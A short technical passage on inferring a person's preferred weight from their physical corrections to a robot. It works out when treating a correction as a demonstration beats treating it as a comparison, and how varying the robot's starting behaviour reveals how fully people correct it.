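How much of the error a person must correct before the demonstration reading becomes more accurate than the comparison reading depends on what the robot believed beforehand. Suppose the robot considered all weights from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the person's true weight is 0.8. If η is the fraction of the error corrected, the comparison reading's average weight after the correction is 0.6 + 0.15η. Its error is therefore 0.2 − 0.15η, while the demonstration reading's error is 0.6(1 − η). The comparison reading thus gives the better estimate from a single correction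 until η reaches about 0.89, after which the demonstration reading does.

People are more likely to get that far when correcting is easy and someone has asked them for their best result, not just an acceptable one. Designers can check whether people do by varying the robot's starting behaviour. The slope of the end height against the starting height is 1 − η, so in this example the demonstration reading is better when the slope is below about 0.11. The starting heights should lie on both sides of the ideal, since a person who always stops at 0.3 on the way down also produces a slope of zero.
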